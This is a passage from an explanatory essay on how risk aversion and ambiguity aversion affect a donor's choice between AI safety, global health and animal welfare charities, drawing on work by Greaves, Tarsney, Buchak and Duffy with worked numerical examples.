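With r(p) = p², each donor values Risky at ¼ × 4 = 1 and Safe at 2 − x, so both choose Safe if x is below 1. Together they achieve 4 − 2x, but they would have saved four lives for certain if both had chosen Risky. If x is 0.9, they give up the equivalent of 1.8 of those four lives.

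Greaves and colleagues turn this into an argument with two premises:

1. Truly benevolent preferences can't lead to strong collective defeat of goodness.
2. Aversion to risk in one's own difference can.

It follows that this aversion isn't truly benevolent. Strong collective defeat means that in some situation where everyone agrees on the probabilities, every stable combination of choices is worse than another available combination, whatever happens. A combination is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if nobody would want to change her own choice given the others' choices.

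The case of Rio and Renzo establishes the second premise, but the first is harder to defend, because benevolent people also get bad results together. Two friends can miss each other at lunch because each guesses wrongly where the other will go. Or they can both go for pizza, although both prefer curry, because each expects to find the other there. A phone call would solve either problem, but talking would not change Rio and Renzo's choices, and each would still choose Safe. Both would sign a binding contract to choose Risky, because signing would be certain to make a difference, but without a contract neither would choose Risky, even if they had agreed to.

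People who all maximize expected total welfare and agree on the probabilities can't suffer strong collective defeat. The combination of choices with the highest expected total is stable, because nobody could improve on it by changing only her own choice. The proof also works for people who all apply the same risk function to total welfare.

It doesn't work for people with different risk functions, as the case of Hong and Liu shows. Hong has k = 2 and Liu is risk-neutral, but both care only about the total number of lives saved, which depends on their choices and a fair coin.

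| Lives saved (heads or tails) | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses A | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
| Hong chooses B | 98 for certain | 49 or 149 |

Hong and Liu each prefer B whatever the other does, Hong because it is less risky and Liu because it saves one more life on average. Together they save 49 or 149 lives, although they would have saved 50 or 150 if both had chosen A. So the first premise also counts against ordinary outcome risk aversion, at least when people are risk-averse to different degrees.

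Greaves and colleagues suggest two responses. One is that benevolence may require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, such as risk neutrality. That would count against REU as a guide for donors, since REU lets each of them use her own risk function. The other is to narrow the definition of collective defeat to exclude this case, but then the premise starts to look designed to reach the conclusion. In a talk on this work, Greaves also admits that no individual can make both donors act differently, which is a reason to doubt that either one lacks benevolence. The coin argument is the stronger of the two arguments because it involves only one person and so avoids these problems.

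Neither argument shows directly that giving to health rather than AI safety is a mistake. Rio and Renzo could do better for certain because their risks cancel out. If thousands of donors moved their money from malaria nets to AI safety, their risks wouldn't cancel out. The world would lose the benefit of the nets, and the move would very probably make no difference to whether humanity survived.

### Wanting a meaningful life

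Greaves and colleagues suspect that people keep this attitude after hearing the objections because they want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant with her life. If she gives the same money to prevent extinction and it makes no difference, she may feel that she made the sacrifice for nothing. Greaves and colleagues allow that other motives may also play a part, such as the thought that we have stronger reasons of compassion or justice to help people who are poor and ill now.

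They doubt that the wish for meaning can justify the aversion. If a donor wants to find meaning in benevolence and learns that her preferences conflict with it, changing them would be more meaningful than keeping them. This argument is convincing if she describes her aim that way, but less so if she just wants to have saved somebody and admits that this is partly for her own sake.

A totalist could try to count the meaning a donor finds in having made a difference as part of her own welfare. But to justify choosing the sure life-year over the AI safety gift in the earlier illustration, that meaning would have to be worth almost ten million life-years, or about 140,000 whole lives.

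### Clatterbuck's defense

Hayley Clatterbuck of WIT, the Worldview Investigations Team at Rethink Priorities, offers two other defenses, without claiming that either is decisive.

One defense of this aversion treats it as a practical rule for a donor who ultimately cares about the whole world. She usually knows much more about what her gift will add than about how much value the world will contain in total. If she gives to a malaria charity, for example, she can make an educated guess about how much good her gift will do, but she has no idea what the world's total value will be. Utilitarians sometimes defend looking after one's own family in a similar way, because people know best what those close to them need. Perhaps a donor who can't estimate the total does best by choosing acts that will probably help and avoiding those that might make things worse.

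But this reason for thinking about differences doesn't justify being averse to risk in them. A donor who maximizes the expected difference she makes needs to know no more about the rest of the world than a donor who is risk-averse about that difference. Clatterbuck also points out that the rest of the world affects how cautious a person should be. Someone who owes a violent bookmaker $1,000 tomorrow should take safe bets if she already has $950, but probably needs a long shot if she has only $100. A rule that ignores how much she starts with ranks the bets the same way in both cases.

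The rule also has to avoid dominated options, and Clatterbuck suggests a test for this. The risky option can't dominate the cautious one if its worst result is worse and the value of the rest of the world is independent of what the gift achieves. By this test, the coin argument probably doesn't count against choosing malaria nets over work on existential risk. But the test is reliable only if there is a limit to how bad the rest of the world could be.

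The other defense is that making a difference may be valuable in itself. Clatterbuck describes a major philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient, but there are so many of them that the expected benefit is larger. Many people would object that she is almost certainly wasting the money. They aren't making the gift or worrying about the meaning of Jane's life, so their objection isn't self-centered in the way Greaves and colleagues suppose. Similarly, spending all of humanity's resources on preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen would seem a tragic waste for humanity as a whole.

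This shows that people can be averse to futile gifts without being vain. But an impartial observer who disliked futility in each gift separately would still advise both Rio and Renzo to choose Safe, and the result would certainly be worse. An observer who cared only about what all the gifts achieve together would avoid that mistake, but she would then be close to caring about how the world turns out.

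WIT also draws on the common belief that what we cause matters more morally than what we allow, and on the idea that improvement is good in itself. The belief about causing may support a duty not to do harm, but as a reason for giving, it seems to favor Jacinta, who jumped into the pond before a better rescuer could. If improvement is good in itself, Jon has some reason to hope for a severe landslide. A strict totalist can't accept either idea, because both count something other than welfare toward the value of the world.

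### Repairing the theory

In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) sympathizes with aversion to risk in the difference one makes, but thinks the standard version exaggerates the importance of possible harm and treats doing nothing as special, which a consequentialist has no reason to do. St Jules proposes several changes to that version.

A donor could treat gains and losses alike, giving less than proportional weight to very large ones of either kind. St Jules uses the arctangent function, which flattens out in both directions. A gift that is slightly more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it then counts as slightly better than doing nothing, whereas under the standard theory it can count as far worse. But the donor would still choose a sure life-year over the gift. She would also still choose A in the coin case when x is small, because gains have diminishing value for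 her.

We could compare the worst outcome with the gift to the worst outcome without it, then the next worst, and so on, instead of comparing the outcomes with and without the gift for each result of the coin toss. In the coin case, A adds 10 to both outcomes, while B adds 10 to the worse one and 10 + x to the better one, so the donor chooses B. St Jules shows that a donor who compares outcomes this way will never choose a dominated option.

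Sorting also removes the exaggerated fear of doing harm. For the gift with a 3-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a 2-in-a-billion chance of causing it, sorting leaves only the net effect, a one-in-a-billion chance of adding the whole future. At k = 2, the gift's value rises from −40 million life-years to 0.01, which is the same as for a gift that can't do harm and still much less than a sure life-year. But as St Jules notes, the sorted comparison can depend on the welfare of beings whom the gift doesn't affect, which is odd for a theory about the difference one makes.

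We could also use each option in turn as the baseline, rather than always comparing with doing nothing, and combine the results. This makes the standing orders from the earlier example irrelevant, but it can favor long shots. With k = 2, switching to the AI safety gift looked slightly bad and switching away from it looked terrible, so a donor who gives both comparisons equal weight should clearly choose AI safety.

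Part of the reason is that the AI safety gift has a much higher expected value. To remove that difference, *Better difference-making views* compares two options with the same expected value: saving one life for certain, and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The sure option will probably save one more life than the gamble, but there is a small chance that it will save almost a million fewer, and that possible loss alarms a risk-averse person. St Jules finds that such a person can prefer the gamble, and guesses that this is true for every increasing concave utility function.

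That guess is too strong. If utility rises in proportion to the difference up to one life and hardly at all beyond that, the sure option ranks higher. Under REU, the two options tie at k = 2. The sure option ranks higher for people less cautious than this and the long shot for people more cautious, which is the opposite of what most people who dislike long shots would want from the theory.

Another drawback of comparing every option with every other is that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. St Jules finds this acceptable when there is a good explanation for it, but admits that some of the proposed explanations are rather contrived.

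### Judging many risks together

Another response to caution is that people consider too few risks at once. The cautious doctor in Stefánsson's example should refuse to give a single patient a treatment that might do harm. If patients' results are independent, treating two is worth −0.125 to her, but treating three is worth about +0.09, so she should treat all three. If all three treatments were certain to turn out the same way, they would be worth −0.75, and she should refuse.

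In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues more generally that if we consider the whole series of decisions each choice belongs to, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we always maximize expected value. So if the series should guide each choice, we should ignore risk.

A planner who faces such gambles one at a time may have trouble following this advice. She knows she will refuse the last one because it will stand alone. That leaves the one before it effectively alone too, and by the same reasoning she refuses them all. Stefánsson thinks she has to stick to a plan even when she would rather not, or bind herself in advance, as governments do when they pass laws that stop them from interfering with the central bank.

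The losses must also be small, or the planner must be able to stop them. In the 1990s Sweden opened its state-funded schools to private companies. Most experts now think the results were harmful, but the companies had become a powerful interest group and the policy proved hard to reverse. Extinction violates this condition much more clearly, because it ends the series of gambles. Stefánsson explicitly says that the argument doesn't cover gambles that risk extinction. Someone who expects a hundred more favorable gambles has more to lose from extinction than someone who looks only two gambles ahead, so taking the long view should make her more careful about extinction.

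For a donor who dislikes risk in the difference she herself makes, however, judging her gifts together can strengthen the case for AI safety, just as pooling money with other donors can. Suppose she has k = 2 and makes 40 gifts over her lifetime, each adding a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. Together they are worth 16 life-years, or 0.4 each, compared with 0.01 for a gift judged alone. That is still less than the 40 life-years she could have saved for certain, but with more than 100 gifts, giving to AI safety is worth more. The gifts needn't be independent gambles, because each one adds to her chance of making a single decisive difference.

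### A very uncertain world

Stefánsson's second argument applies even to a single choice. Suppose a planner thinks total welfare over the coming period will probably be about 100 units but could be anywhere from −5 to 205. With r(x) = x² and the probabilities Stefánsson assumes, she values this prospect at about 62.02. If she also takes a 50/50 gamble between losing 1 and gaining 2, the value rises to about 62.27, so she should accept a gamble she would refuse on its own. The gain is 0.25, half of the gamble's expected value. If the possible totals were spread more smoothly over a wide range, the gain would approach the full 0.5.

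Tarsney's argument in *Exceeding Expectations* is more ambitious, because it doesn't depend on how risk-averse the person is. He proposes that we may choose any option that no other option dominates. This sounds far too permissive, since without other uncertainty it would let someone save one life for certain rather than a thousand with a probability of 99%. But enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can make the option with the higher expected value dominant. Three conditions matter:

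- The value of the rest of the world must be independent of which option we choose and how it turns out.
- Extreme values must not become unlikely too quickly. The familiar bell curve falls too fast, but a curve that falls by the same proportion with each step away from its peak is good enough.
- The uncertainty must be wide compared with what is at stake.

Suppose our uncertainty follows a curve of the second kind, called a Laplace distribution, and let ρ be the distance from its peak at which the curve has fallen to about 37% of its height. Then a gift with a chance p of adding V dominates a gift that is sure to add b if

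p × (1 − e^(−V/ρ)) > 1 − e^(−b/ρ)

When ρ is much larger than V, the test is almost the same as the expected-value test, p × V > b. When V is much larger than ρ, the test becomes roughly p > b/ρ, and making V even larger no longer helps. Tarsney's theory therefore lets us refuse tiny chances of astronomical gains while requiring us to maximize expected value in more ordinary choices.

The formula also shows how Clatterbuck's test can fail. Suppose one option is certain to add 1, while another has an even chance of adding 4 or nothing. The cautious option has the better worst result, but if ρ is 10, the risky option dominates it, because the rest of the world could always be worse.

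Evie's $1,000 can buy either a 1-in-100-billion chance of preventing extinction or malaria nets worth about 17.5 life-years. If survival is worth 10¹⁶ life-years, AI safety dominates once ρ is about 1.75 trillion life-years, which is 175 years of life for ten billion people. If the chance is one in a trillion trillion, as Evie fears, ρ has to be ten trillion times larger, and the future has to be vast enough for AI safety to have the higher expected value.

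*Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems* points out that Tarsney's argument assumes we care about total good and may not apply to people who care about their own difference. But the argument still weakens their position, because if the world is uncertain enough, a donor who chooses malaria nets over AI safety to be sure of helping is choosing a dominated option, as she did in the coin case.

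Background uncertainty could also answer Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction. In his model, preventing extinction increases the probability of the long happy future 100 times as much as it increases the probability of the long miserable one. With the same kind of curve, prevention dominates doing nothing if ρ is at least 10¹⁹ divided by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ life-years. A totalist with that much uncertainty about the rest of the world should then want to prevent extinction, however risk-averse she is.

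Tarsney's argument doesn't need a series of gambles to average out, so it can apply even though extinction can happen only once. Its independence condition is harder to meet. Much of our uncertainty about total welfare concerns whether humanity will survive and how good its future will be, but none of this counts as background uncertainty here because the gift might change those outcomes. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the past and any life elsewhere in the universe. A totalist who thinks there may be many other civilizations could easily be uncertain by more than 2 × 10¹⁸ life-years. But if AI threatens all of them in the same way, whether we survive is evidence about whether they do, so their welfare is not independent of ours.

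## Aversion to unknown probabilities

The calculations so far have used definite probabilities, such as a one-in-a-billion chance that a gift decides whether humanity survives. But nobody knows the real figure. Some donors avoid AI safety because the chance is unknown rather than because it is small, and they might accept long odds if they knew what the odds were. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion. They use "risk" for uncertainty with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

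### Two urns

One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You choose an urn, draw a ball at random and win $100 if it is red. Many people prefer the urn with the known mixture, and they still prefer it when black is the winning color instead.

Expected utility theory can't explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins must think the chance of drawing red from the other urn is below 50%. If she also prefers it when black wins, she must think the chance of drawing black is below 50% too. But the two chances have to add up to 100%.

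The danger from AI is like the unknown urn in two ways. People disagree widely about how likely extinction is. We also don't know how much any gift would lower the risk. Greaves and colleagues point out that good evidence constrains our estimates of what the best health programs achieve, whereas we can't learn from experiments in the same way how to prevent extinction from AI. (Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks, because we can estimate fairly well what it would cost to reduce the danger.)

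The urn comparison may understate our uncertainty about AI, since we at least know that the ball will be red or black. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that analysts can't list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. By contrast, a regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage looks like, and mainly needs to find out how often it happens. For AI, the paper proposes that some teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 questionnaire, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

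This problem is less serious for a totalist who only wants to know how likely extinction is, since extinction is a single outcome however it happens. But it is hard to estimate how much a project would lower the risk without some idea of how extinction would happen.

### Mixing the best and worst estimates

A popular rule for such cases starts with a set of probability functions, each of which gives a probability to every outcome. The set contains all the functions that the person takes seriously. She works out an option's expected utility under each of them, and then mixes the lowest result with the highest:

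value = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

Someone with α = 0.5 is neutral about ambiguity, someone with α above 0.5 is averse to it, and someone with α = 1 considers only the worst case. Here, α is always the weight on the worst case, as in Greaves and colleagues' version of the rule, even when discussing Buchak's examples. In her article, α is the weight on the highest expected utility, so an ambiguity-averse person has an α below 0.5.

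In the beach example, suppose one forecaster gives cold, warm and hot weather probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and another gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The trip's expected utility is 4.7 on the first forecast and 3.3 on the second. With α = 0.75, the trip is worth 0.75 × 3.3 + 0.25 × 4.7 = 3.65. Similarly, if the chance of winning with the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, a bet on it is worth $45 to this person, compared with $50 for the known urn. (A footnote in the working paper by Greaves and colleagues accidentally reverses this preference.)

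A person can be averse to ambiguity without being averse to risk, and vice versa. Someone averse to both can calculate an option's REU under each probability function and then take a weighted average of the lowest and highest values.

A weakness of the rule is that it uses only the highest and lowest probabilities in a person's set. Suppose survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, and a person with α = 0.75 thinks the risk of extinction is between 1% and 20%. She values the world's prospects at 84.75. If she adds Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% to her set, the value falls to about 25, however much she doubts that estimate.

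### A program with an uncertain effect

Suppose the risk is again between 1% and 20%, and a program would cut it by 5% relative to its starting level. If the risk is 20%, it falls to 19% and the program adds 1 unit of expected value. If the risk is 1%, it falls to 0.95% and the program adds 0.05 units. The same money could instead buy a guaranteed benefit of 0.5 units.

Someone who dislikes ambiguity about how the world turns out considers both its worst and best prospects. The program raises the worst from 80 to 81 and the best from 99 to 99.05. If she gives the worst prospect a weight of α = 0.75, the weighted gain is 0.76, so she chooses the program. Her aversion to ambiguity counts in the program's favor because the program does the most good if the danger is large, and she gives that case extra weight.

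Someone who dislikes ambiguity about her own effect considers the smallest and largest difference she might make. Her worst case is that the danger is small, because she can then prevent very little. With a weight of α = 0.75 on the worst case, she values the program at 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.29 and chooses the sure benefit.

The table also shows what happens when we don't know how well the program works.

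| Effect of the program on the risk | World, α = 0.5 | World, α = 0.75 | Own difference, α = 0.5 | Own difference, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 5% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Cuts it by between 2% and 8% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Anything from an 8% cut to a 3% increase | −0.26 | −0.43 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

In the second row, ambiguity aversion still raises the program's value for someone who cares about the world and lowers it for someone who cares about the difference she herself makes. But the two disagree even at α = 0.5, because the worst case for the world is a large danger and a program that hardly works, while the best case for the difference she makes is a large danger and a program that works well.

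Greaves and colleagues argue that ambiguity about the world's fate is no clear reason to avoid work on reducing extinction risk. That risk is extremely ambiguous whatever the donor does, and they see no particular reason to think that trying to reduce it makes it more ambiguous. The first two rows of the table support their argument, because the program narrows the range of possible risks. In the third row, the program might do harm, which widens the range, and both people reject it at α = 0.75.

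The argument also assumes that extinction is the worst outcome. In Pettigrew's model, preventing extinction raises expected utility by about 1,001 million units. If the long miserable future were twice as likely as the long happy one, prevention would lower it by about 1,009 million. A totalist who considers both sets of probabilities plausible, and is at all averse to ambiguity about the world, should not pay to prevent extinction.

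When a gift can't do harm, though, ambiguity aversion is a weaker objection to AI safety than it might seem. Suppose Evie thinks the chance that her $1,000 is decisive could be anything from one in a trillion trillion to one in 100 billion, and survival is worth 10¹⁶ life-years. At α = 0.75, she gives a quarter of the weight to the higher figure, so the gift is worth 25,000 life-years to her, compared with about 17.5 for malaria nets. She would prefer the nets only if her α were above 0.9998. By contrast, aversion to risk in the difference she makes, with k = 2, would leave the gift nearly worthless to her even if she were sure of the higher figure.

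The possibility that a gift does harm matters much more. At α = 0.75, a gift is worse than nothing if the largest increase in extinction risk that the donor takes seriously is more than a third of the largest reduction. A donor who worries that safety work speeds up AI could easily believe the possible increase is that large.

### What people will pay for prevention

The economists Alary, Gollier and Treich study a similar question about insurance in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (2012), using a theory that takes every estimate into account, not only the extremes. They show that ambiguity aversion always raises what people will pay to remove a risk completely, because doing so also removes the ambiguity.

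The results for merely lowering a risk are mixed. Ambiguity aversion usually makes people willing to pay less for prevention that lowers the probability of a loss by the same number of percentage points on every estimate. This is because they act as if the loss were more likely, and paying for prevention hurts most when they have also suffered the loss. But Arthur Snow had earlier shown that ambiguity aversion raises spending on prevention that lowers the probability by the same proportion on every estimate, as in the first row of the table above, at least when only two outcomes are possible.

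The negative result depends on money being worth more after the loss, which is unlikely if the loss is death. In *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion* (2008), Treich finds that ambiguity aversion raises the value of reducing a risk of death if money is worth more to people when they are alive than when they are dead. But the effect is usually modest, and Treich thinks it can hardly justify the large extra margins that environmental policy seems to include for ambiguous risks.

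The effect of ambiguity aversion on prevention also depends on timing. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) considers people who pay for prevention one period before they find out whether the loss happens, and gives plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion makes them spend more. This fits AI safety better, since the work has to come before the danger.

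These models describe people protecting themselves, so the aversion they model is closer to aversion to ambiguity about the world than to a donor's worry about how much difference she makes.

### Ambiguity and the choice of charity

Buchak returns to her comparison of health programs, existential insurance and existential lottery tickets, this time with ambiguity about how well the last two work. Each still changes the probability of its event by one percentage point on a middling estimate, but the true figure could be higher or lower by up to s. An ambiguity-averse person values the insurance and the lottery ticket equally, at

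1 − (2α − 1) × 100s

The health program is worth 1, so she prefers it to the other two, which are worth only 0.75 if s is half a percentage point and α = 0.75. Of the attitudes Buchak considers, only ambiguity aversion can put the health program first when the three programs are equally good on average. It may therefore explain the preference for malaria nets better than risk aversion about the world does.

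Someone who is averse to both risk and ambiguity has reasons to choose the insurance and reasons to choose the health program. Suppose again that the good and bad events each have a 10% probability and r(x) = x², and let α = 0.75. If s is half a percentage point, the insurance is worth 1.36, so she still prefers it to the health program. If s is a full percentage point, the insurance might not work at all. It is then worth 0.91, and she prefers the health program.

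This comparison treats the existing probability of the bad event as known and only the program's effect as ambiguous. For AI, the existing risk is ambiguous too, so a program that works best when the danger is large can reduce the overall ambiguity. Buchak allows for this in her discussion of splitting donations, where she says an ambiguity-averse donor may prefer to give everything to a charity that hedges against ambiguity already in the world.

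Otherwise, splitting helps only if the charities' possible probabilities of success constrain each other. Each of the donor's two charities does 1 or 2 units of good per $100. Suppose each has either a 25% or a 75% chance of the better result, and she has $200 and α = 0.75. Giving it all to one charity is worth 2.75. If she knows that one charity's chance is 75% whenever the other's is 25%, splitting is worth 3, because the ambiguity cancels out. If both chances could be low together, splitting is also worth 2.75.

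An ambiguity-averse funder might therefore split money between AI safety projects that rely on opposing theories of how AI will go wrong, but not between projects that rely on the same theory.

A donor may no longer have a reason to split her donations if she cares about how the world goes rather than the difference she makes. Greaves and colleagues imagine Catalina, who can befriend politicians before an election whose result is highly ambiguous. The stronger her relationship with the winning party, the more she can later improve the country. She should befriend both parties if she dislikes ambiguity about her own effect, but concentrate on the party that would otherwise govern worse if she dislikes ambiguity about how the country fares.

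### Two lifesaving bets

In one respect, aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes is easier to defend than aversion to risk about it. Greaves and colleagues accept that an ambiguity-averse donor need never choose a stochastically dominated option. But they show that several such donors, acting separately, can still together produce a result that is certain to be worse.

Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of the two urns. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn does as much good as saving 10.5. If they choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they should both choose the unknown one.

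Suppose each thinks her chance of winning with the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%. At α = 0.75, she values that bet at 0.45 × 10.5, or about 4.7 lives, compared with 5 for the known urn. Both therefore choose the known urn, as they would for any α above about 0.62, and together save 10 lives instead of 10.5. If they disliked ambiguity only in the total number of lives saved, they could agree to use the unknown urn and neither would want to back out.

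As with Rio and Renzo, the better result is certain only because the two bets cancel out. Donations to AI safety don't cancel out like this if they all rely on the same guess about what works.

### Health gifts are ambiguous too

The evidence for malaria nets is good but imprecise. Buchak cites estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that preventing one death costs between $2,676 and $7,458. She adds that some of the data rest on best guesses and that the programs may have indirect effects. The range of costs alone makes little difference, lowering the value of a gift by about a quarter at α = 0.75 compared with α = 0.5.

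The indirect effects are a much bigger problem. Saving a child changes who is born later, how large the population is and perhaps how a country develops. Greaves and colleagues note that once we count effects on the further future, donations to health are at least as ambiguous as donations to prevent extinction, and plausibly more so.

Suppose Evie spends her $1,000 on nets, expecting to add 17.5 life-years, but thinks the gift might also very slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction. At α = 0.75, the nets are worse than doing nothing if the possible change in either direction is more than about 1 in 290 trillion. Nobody could rule out an effect that small, so ambiguity aversion can count against the nets, as can aversion to risk in the difference she makes.

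Ignoring effects that nobody has evidence about would make the nets attractive again, but it would also exclude much of the case for AI safety. If she counts the remote effects of both gifts, AI safety may even be the better choice. Its supporters can at least argue that work meant to prevent extinction is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, whereas we have little idea whether saving a child's life would raise or lower it.

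## AI safety against global health and animal welfare in numerical models

Most of the comparisons so far set AI safety against malaria nets or an imaginary sure benefit. A totalist also has to consider farmed animals, because their welfare counts too and some campaigns help a great many of them per dollar. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy compares global health, animal welfare and work on existential risk (the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential) under several attitudes to risk. Existential risk work can still rank first for people who are averse to bad outcomes for the world, but it ranks below campaigns for hens for people who are moderately averse to making no difference or doing harm.

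### The projects and the inputs

The health options are the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and a group lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries. The animal options are campaigns that press companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, a program to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical program to reduce harmful ammonia in shrimp farms.

Duffy also considers two hypothetical projects on existential risk. The "risky" project has a higher expected value than the "conservative" one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Neither is specific to AI, though AI safety work could fit either description. Each has two versions, one with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and the other 10,000 to 100,000 years.

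Duffy measures everything in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. To convert animal suffering into DALYs, the model multiplies the chance that the animal is sentient by its welfare range. The welfare range is the gap between the best and worst states the animal can experience, relative to the same gap for a human.

| | Chance of sentience, average | Welfare range if sentient, 90% interval | Welfare range, average |
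|---|---|---|---|
| Hens | 90% | 0.02 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Shrimp | 40% | 0.01 to 2 | 0.44 |

Surprisingly, a sentient shrimp counts for more than a hen on average, partly because the interval for shrimp is wide and a few very high values pull up the average. Duffy explains that, in addition, under one of the theories behind these estimates, simpler animals may be less able to dampen a bad experience by putting it in context.

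### How the models represent caution

To model aversion to bad outcomes for the world, Duffy uses REU with eight possible states. Each state is a combination of whether hens are sentient and suffering immensely, whether shrimp are, and whether an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future.

Three other models evaluate the difference the donor makes. One applies REU to that difference, and another applies weighted-linear utility. Under both, a project on existential risk makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The third counts any change in the probability of catastrophe as a difference but gives extra weight to the worst estimates of that change, so it is a model of ambiguity aversion. Duffy also adds ambiguity aversion to the REU model.

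Weighted-linear utility, which Duffy takes from a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson, gives an outcome more weight the worse it is, rather than the lower it ranks. If w(u) is the weight on an outcome with utility u, then

WLU = [p₁w(u₁)u₁ + … + pₙw(uₙ)uₙ] / [p₁w(u₁) + … + pₙw(uₙ)]

Suppose a coin flip brings either −100 or 100. Under weighted-linear utility, with weights of 2 for the loss and ½ for the gain, the flip is worth (−100 + 25) / 1.25 = −60. Under REU with r(x) = x², it is worth −50, because the loss gets three quarters of the weight and the gain one quarter. If the loss grows to −1,000, those shares stay the same under REU, but weighted-linear utility gives the larger loss more weight.

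### Where existential-risk work loses first place

Duffy describes how averse someone is to making no difference using a choice between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. Duffy calls someone "moderately" averse if they require at least a 5% chance. With r(x) = x^k, k is then about 1.54, close to the 1.5 that Pettigrew calls moderate. Duffy chose this level partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%.

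The table shows the value of $1,000 under each rule, with moderate risk aversion and the higher of two levels of ambiguity aversion. The figures are approximate because Duffy publishes the results as rounded logarithms. The units can differ between columns, so comparisons across columns mean little.

| | Expected value | REU | REU with ambiguity aversion | Change in probability, with ambiguity aversion | REU of own difference | Weighted-linear utility |
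|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, long-lasting | 100,000 | 20,000 | −16,000 | −130,000 | −200,000 | −250,000 |
| Conservative project, long-lasting | 40,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 | −6,300 | −6,300 |
| Risky project, shorter | 1,600 | 200 | −160 | −1,300 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Conservative project, shorter | 630 | 80 | 40 | 320 | −60 | −40 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,200 | 1,200 | 630 | 630 | 630 | 400 |
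| Less ammonia for shrimp | 1,500 | 500 | 80 | 60 | 130 | 160 |
| Stunning shrimp | 38 | 25 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 13 |

Under plain REU, the long-lasting risky project still ranks first. When ambiguity aversion is added, it ranks below doing nothing, and the long-lasting conservative project ranks first. If the effects of both projects last no more than about 1,000 years, cage-free campaigns rank first in all five risk-averse columns.

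In the last two columns, all the existential-risk projects are worse than doing nothing, so cage-free campaigns win even if those projects' effects last much longer. Less than moderate risk aversion is enough for this result. Under REU of one's own difference, Duffy finds that a donor who needs a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 people should refuse all four projects. Cage-free campaigns overtake existential-risk work somewhere between a threshold of 1%, which is risk neutrality, and 3%, which corresponds to a k of about 1.31.

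A totalist might object that a future of 100,000 years is too short. With ten billion people alive at a time, it contains 10¹⁵ life-years, a tenth of the figure used for survival in earlier examples. Duffy stops at 100,000 years because some later event might undo the project's effect. A longer future would raise the projects' value in the columns where it is positive but lower it in the last two columns. When the conservative project's effects last about 100 times longer, its value falls from −60 to −6,300, because any catastrophe it causes also destroys more.

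Cage-free campaigns do well under every rule because hens are very likely sentient, billions of them live in cages, and there is evidence that the campaigns work. They are worse than doing nothing only at the highest level of weighted-linear aversion that Duffy tests. Aversion to making no difference also changes the ranking within global health. The road safety group has about a 24% chance of success and the same expected value as malaria nets, but it loses at least half its value relative to nets at low to moderate levels of this aversion.

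### Counting only the next few generations

Much of the value of the long-lasting projects comes from people who will live thousands of years from now. In a companion study for Rethink Priorities, Duffy asks whether existential-risk work still competes if we count only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years. A totalist can't accept that limit, but the study is useful to someone who doubts that today's work can affect the distant future.

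Duffy considers 12 ways in which spending $100 million on existential risk might turn out. The important variable is how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of risk $1 billion removes. If eight billion people live through the next 150 years, they will live 1.2 trillion years in total, so removing one basis point of risk is worth 120 million years of life. At one basis point per $1 billion, $1,000 buys about 120 years.

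Existential-risk work has higher expected value than malaria nets if $1 billion reduces existential risk by more than about 0.16 basis points. The threshold for beating cage-free campaigns is about 9 basis points, or about 0.6 if we use much lower welfare ranges for hens (0.01 to 0.04).

Clatterbuck (2024) reports in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that researchers typically say an effective project reduces existential risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion. Depending on where in that range it falls, existential-risk work could rank first, second or last by expected value when compared with cage-free campaigns and malaria nets. Cage-free campaigns always rank above malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill's minimum estimate for AI safety is 0.1 basis points per $1 billion. At that rate, AI safety would rank slightly below malaria nets if only the next few generations counted.

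The next table gives the value of $1,000 under each rule in five of Duffy's scenarios. Risk aversion is moderate for REU and low for the other two risk-averse rules. For REU of one's own difference, low aversion means the 3% threshold.

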